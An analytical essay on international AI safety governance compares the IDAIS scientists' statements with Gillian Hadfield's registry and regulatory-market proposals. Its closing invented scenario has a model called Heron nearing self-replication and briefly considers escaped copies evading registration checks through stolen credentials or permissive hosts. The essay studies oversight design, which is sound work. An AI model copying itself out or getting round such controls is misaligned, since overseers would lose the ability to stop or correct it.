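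The London text has no red lines, safety cases or new international body. It treats loss of human control mainly as a later danger, for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning. This programme is much narrower than the Venice one, but it may be easier for governments to accept. The United States and China both want to stop criminal groups from shutting down their hospitals, and they can cooperate on this without admitting that their own laboratories are dangerous.

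### Have governments acted on the proposals?

Zhang Ya-Qin, one of the conveners, makes the most direct claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's report on Venice, he says that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He doesn't name any law or policy, or any government other than China's. Zhang is well placed to know about China, but he is also describing the success of his own project.

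Later Chinese policy resembles the statements in some ways. The conference in Shanghai in July 2025 released an action plan with proposals for emergency response, sharing information about threats, and safety tests that different countries would recognise. Concordia AI cautions that the plan came from the conference and not directly from the central government, and that it is unclear who would carry it out. Premier Li Qiang told the same conference that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of his speech a year earlier, so they may not reflect the statement that the scientists had just presented to senior officials.

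A year later, in a speech, Xi Jinping made his first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists. It is unclear whether he meant the same risks as the IDAIS scientists. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) interprets such remarks more hopefully.

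The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI took a more concrete step in July 2025, when they published a framework for managing severe AI risks. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. An accompanying report gives the results of testing 18 models against them. The framework is close to the Venice design, but Zhou had already proposed warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The dialogues may have taken the ideas from the laboratory, or both may have drawn on safety policies that Western companies had already published.

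OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, as it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. The first review matters because a dangerous model can do harm before any customer sees it. But OpenAI set this rule for itself, whereas the Venice signatories wanted developers to satisfy a public authority, with outside auditors checking the evidence. Safety cases were also common in other branches of engineering long before the dialogues, so OpenAI's decision is no evidence that it followed IDAIS.

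The US government has been openly hostile to the larger plan. At the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, it rejected global governance of AI. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a session at the summit on coordinating safety between countries, where Russell spoke. In July the United States sent working-level representatives to a United Nations dialogue on AI, where a White House adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

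Other governments don't necessarily share the scientists' priorities either. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers collected before the UN meeting, most groups put safety first. Governments were the only group whose first priority was building up their own AI capacity. This is a problem for the dialogues because most of their proposals need governments to act.

Supporters of cooperation respond to the American position by proposing to limit cooperation to dangers that both countries face. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an article on US–China cooperation on AI safety, Xiao (2026) accepts that talks can't end the strategic competition but argues that they can help the two countries manage common risks, build technical confidence and avoid a crisis. Xiao has a connection to the dialogues as a deputy head of the Tsinghua institute directed by Xue Lan, an IDAIS signatory.

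Even limited cooperation carries some risk, because a government that reports how an AI system broke into a power grid may also reveal a weakness that the other side could use. Both governments would need to believe that the benefit of sharing such warnings outweighed this risk.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open official talks on AI, the first since May 2024. After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). A government that rejects global governance can still agree to this, because a channel between two governments needs no international regulator.

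The channel is also the closest answer so far to Hadfield's question, at least for these two countries. No source shows that the dialogues led to the channel. A warning sent through it could reach the other government quickly, but stopping the model would still depend on the law in the country where it is running.

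## How the statements compare with Hadfield's own proposals

Three months before the Ditchley Park meeting, Hadfield asked governments to register powerful AI models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the essay, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher.

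Under their plan, anyone developing a model slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, would have to disclose its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The information would stay confidential, and the developer would keep the model. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would want proof of registration. A developer that gave false or inadequate information could lose its registration, and customers could then no longer legally use its model.

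The office would not test or approve anything. Hadfield and her co-authors wanted governments to find out what developers were building before deciding what else to regulate.

In September 2024, the month of the Venice dialogue, Hadfield and three co-authors worked out the details of a registry in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). In their design, developers register a model before its public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Developers report, among other things, the computing power they used, their security standards, the results of their own tests and how they monitor the model after release. The government runs the registry, outsourcing as little as possible, and can fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover. Hadfield and her co-authors ruled out licences and mandatory standards.

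The first three IDAIS statements also call for registration. In the text CHAI published, the Ditchley statement's registration proposal covers the "creation, sale or use" of models. Including "use" is the closest match with Hadfield's essay, since a registry could easily have put duties only on developers.

This is still weak evidence that she put registration into the statement. The European Union's draft AI Act already included a public database for such models, and a 2021 Chinese regulation had created a registry of algorithms, so the Chinese participants had a working example in their own country.

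The statements are also stricter about timing. Ditchley covers the creation of a model and Beijing covers training runs, so a government could learn of a dangerous model while it was still being developed. Under the 2024 design, a developer could use a model internally for months before having to register it.

Hadfield and the IDAIS signatories also give different reasons for registration. The signatories base their case on the danger of AI. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that the GPT-4 threshold marked the point where governments' knowledge ran out, not the point where danger began. She notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are sure AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, is sure it doesn't. She argues that a government needn't decide who is right before it sets up a registry.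 Unlike the signatories' argument, hers could persuade people who think the danger is imaginary.

By 2026 she was also describing the registry as an "off-switch". If one developer reported a dangerous capability, the government could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using that model. Their software might check the registration each time it called the model. She takes the term from a paper on machines that let people switch them off. Two Ditchley signatories, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, co-wrote it.

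Suspension would work well on a model that a company sells over the internet, but like the Beijing limits on market access, it would do little about a model used only internally. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of an open-weight model that it runs itself. She adds that open-weight models are currently too small to count as frontier models. That is out of date, as the best are now only months behind the leading closed models.

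### Regulatory markets

Hadfield's other main proposal, regulatory markets, is older than the dialogues. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, released a first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), as a preprint in December 2019. They developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), and the journal *Jurimetrics* published a revised text in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark think AI regulation has two problems. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that governments lack the expertise to write detailed technical rules quickly enough. The second, which they call the democratic deficit, is that governments therefore leave the details to industry, and private companies end up deciding how much risk the public should bear.

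A regulatory market is supposed to solve both:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which must show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each developer has to buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
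5. The government audits the regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, while the outcome the government requires sets a minimum standard of safety. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will attract investors and engineers to inventing better tests, as it has to building AI.

Their example of biological weapons shows how this could apply to a red line. The government first asks companies that test models to have "high confidence" that a model doesn't help non-state actors make certain toxins. A group of government-appointed experts judges whether each company's methods meet this standard, and makes the standard more precise as the science improves. A similar group could work out, case by case, what "substantially increase" means in the Beijing red line on weapons.

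The IDAIS statements and Hadfield's proposals both include independent checking. Auditors in the Venice scheme check a developer's claims for a public authority, while Hadfield's private regulators would also write the detailed requirements and enforce them.

### Would competing regulators be too lenient?

Private regulators would sell their services to the companies they regulate, so they could easily win customers by demanding little of them. Hadfield and Clark accept that this is a serious risk and give two examples of how it can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation authority relied heavily on the manufacturer to certify its own systems, and its oversight was badly underfunded.

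They reply that a lenient regulator would lose everything if the government revoked its licence. Supervision should also be easier, since a government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. In her 2026 article, Hadfield adds that public regulators are also open to capture, through campaign finance, lobbying and officials who hope for jobs in industry. She thinks capture is probably no more likely with private regulators and may be less likely.

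This is a good reply where failures are frequent enough to count. If cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as cars overseen by another, the government will find out. The reply is much weaker for the dangers in the IDAIS statements. Before any regulator's customer has released a self-replicating model, a careless regulator would have the same record as a careful one. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, and that takes expertise it was already short of.

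The small number of frontier AI developers is another problem. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a particular type of AI, and frontier AI is close to that point. If the government had licensed only two regulators for it, the government might hesitate to revoke one licence because that would leave the other regulator with a monopoly. A regulatory market looks much more promising for hiring software or self-driving cars than for the models that worry the IDAIS signatories.

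Hadfield and Clark also say that the model can't make up for a government that doesn't want to regulate, a weakness the IDAIS proposals share.

### International agreement

The Beijing signatories wanted countries to adopt globally aligned regulatory requirements. Hadfield and Clark call such harmonisation "often a pipe dream", because governments guard their sovereignty and disagree about what is fair or safe. They cite an effort to harmonise rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

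They suggest letting private regulators operate in many countries at once. In their example, seven regulators check facial recognition software for bias. Three examine the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the regulators that look only at training data. A company that hires one of the statistical regulators can sell in all three countries, even though the three governments have never agreed on a method.

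This works for bias because a bad decision in one country mostly harms people there. But if the Emirates licensed a careless regulator, a model that can copy itself over the internet would endanger Canada and Japan too.

Hadfield signed the Beijing statement but considers the prospects for shared standards between the United States and China "dim". The two positions are compatible if she thinks that countries can agree on a few catastrophic dangers but not on rules for everything AI affects. She and Clark also accept that global standards could emerge as a condition of access to markets, which is the approach the Beijing signatories chose. A footnote to their passage about the United States and China cites the Beijing red lines as a sign that efforts to reach consensus are under way, but doesn't mention that Hadfield signed them. Her 2026 article on legal infrastructure doesn't mention the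 dialogues or red lines.

The Venice statement comes closer to Hadfield's approach. In the version Gardels published, countries may have different safety frameworks but should work towards recognising one another's. Hadfield and Clark also propose mutual recognition. Again, this is a common idea in trade law, so the similarity doesn't show who suggested it in Venice.

Hadfield comes closer to the dialogues in papers with larger groups of authors. Her June 2026 CV lists *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which considers possible international bodies, including one to set safety standards and one for joint safety research. Bengio is the only other author who signed the Ditchley statement. The overlap is much larger for *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the 2024 *Science* article she wrote with all four conveners. Its 25 authors also include Hinton, Xue Lan and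 Dawn Song, who is on the Ditchley list in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The *Science* article calls for a third of AI research funding to go to safety. Versions of the Venice statement differ on this point, so the article is better evidence that Hadfield supports the target.

Another *Science* article from 2024, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, is stricter than her registry proposals. Hadfield, Bengio, Russell and two other authors argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because tests could not reliably show them to be safe. So she has also supported prohibitions outside the dialogues, though alongside two of their conveners.

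The CV also lists her as an adviser to IDAIS since 2024. In January 2025 she spoke on a panel about developing red lines, and in April 2026 she moderated a session in Washington called "AI Safety as a Global Public Good", the phrase in the title of the Venice statement. The CV lists the first four IDAIS meetings but not the London one, which had taken place two months earlier. The list is only a selection, but the omission makes it less likely that she attended.

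### AI agents and American bills

Hadfield's more recent work extends registration from models to AI agents, systems that carry out general instructions by themselves. Millions of agents may run on one model, so registering the model doesn't identify who is responsible for a particular agent. A supplier that takes an order from an agent needs that information to know whom to sue if the agent breaks the contract.

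Hadfield compares this with company law. A business can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders, because the company has registered a name and an address for legal papers. Agents could be publicly registered in a similar way, and anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration. The government could cancel the registration of an agent that broke the law, which would quickly destroy the agent's commercial value.

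An agent's registration could identify a responsible person or company, or the agent itself. *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarises these options from a paper by Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh. In the first, the developer or owner is strictly liable for what the agent does. In the second, the agent is a legal person that can own property and pay its own debts. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will move towards the second, as it did for companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that governments could register agents by extending their existing laws on digital identity. It opposes letting AI companies own or run the system because of the conflict of interest.

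The first three IDAIS statements don't propose registering individual agents. Hadfield's main concern here is keeping contracts and courts working when software does the buying and selling, which is also a more ordinary concern than those raised in the statements.

American lawmakers have meanwhile taken up regulatory markets under another name. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed private body that checks AI systems against outcomes set by government. IVOs feature in a Virginia law, a Connecticut pilot, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. How close each measure comes to Hadfield and Clark's model depends mainly on whether the government can revoke an IVO's licence and whether developers have to use an IVO, since the most dangerous developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme.

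Hadfield has promoted the idea herself. In March 2026 she gave a keynote on IVOs at a workshop in London, briefed Canadian officials on regulatory markets and appeared before a committee of the Ohio House of Representatives. She has also been a senior adviser since 2025 to Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs. Clark's company would be among those that private regulators supervise. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake in the idea, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

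### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory in country A is training a model called Heron, which it plans to sell in A and in country B. A model would have to complete ten steps to copy itself to an outside server and keep running. The government of A has set its early-warning threshold at seven steps. Halfway through training, Heron completes eight.

Under the Venice scheme, the laboratory would have to submit a safety case to A's safety authority, and outside auditors would check the claims in it. The authority could block the release. If A had adopted the optional rule on expert approval, training would also have to stop until independent experts accepted the safety case. A's authority could warn B through the international body if the agreed reporting rules covered crossed thresholds as well as accidents. B could then rely on A's decision, or keep Heron out of its market if A's rules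 fell below the global standard.

Under a regulatory market, the laboratory would report to the private regulator it had hired. The regulator would run its own tests, demand changes and withhold approval if those changes failed. If the laboratory released Heron anyway, it would face government penalties. The government would hear about the eight steps only if the regulator's licence required it to pass on such results. B would license regulators separately, and if it hadn't licensed this one, the laboratory would have to hire another before selling Heron there. Nobody in A would necessarily warn B.

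The laboratory might also respond to a refusal by moving to a more lenient regulator, since Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy. With hiring software, easy switching keeps prices down, but with Heron it could defeat the purpose of the threshold.

Parts of the two schemes could be combined fairly easily. Governments could use the red lines as the outcomes that licensed private regulators have to secure, and those regulators could do the auditing that the Venice signatories wanted. The government would learn about Heron from Hadfield's registry if registration began with the training run, and it could stop sales by suspending the registration.

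The Venice scheme and a regulatory market conflict over who decides whether Heron is safe enough. In the Venice scheme, the authority or the experts it relies on decide, while in a regulatory market the private regulator decides and the government judges the regulator afterwards. Judging afterwards is soon enough for most AI systems but may be too late for a model above an early-warning threshold. A combined scheme would therefore probably have to reserve the decision on such a model for the state and forbid the laboratory to change regulators while the case was open.

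If Heron escaped before anyone reached a decision, suspending its registration would stop lawful customers from using it but would not delete the escaped copies. Agent registration might help, although Hadfield proposed it for a different purpose. An escaped copy needs computers to run on, and a hosting company that had to check every agent's registration would refuse to run it. A copy could still run if it used stolen credentials or found a host in a country with no such rule.
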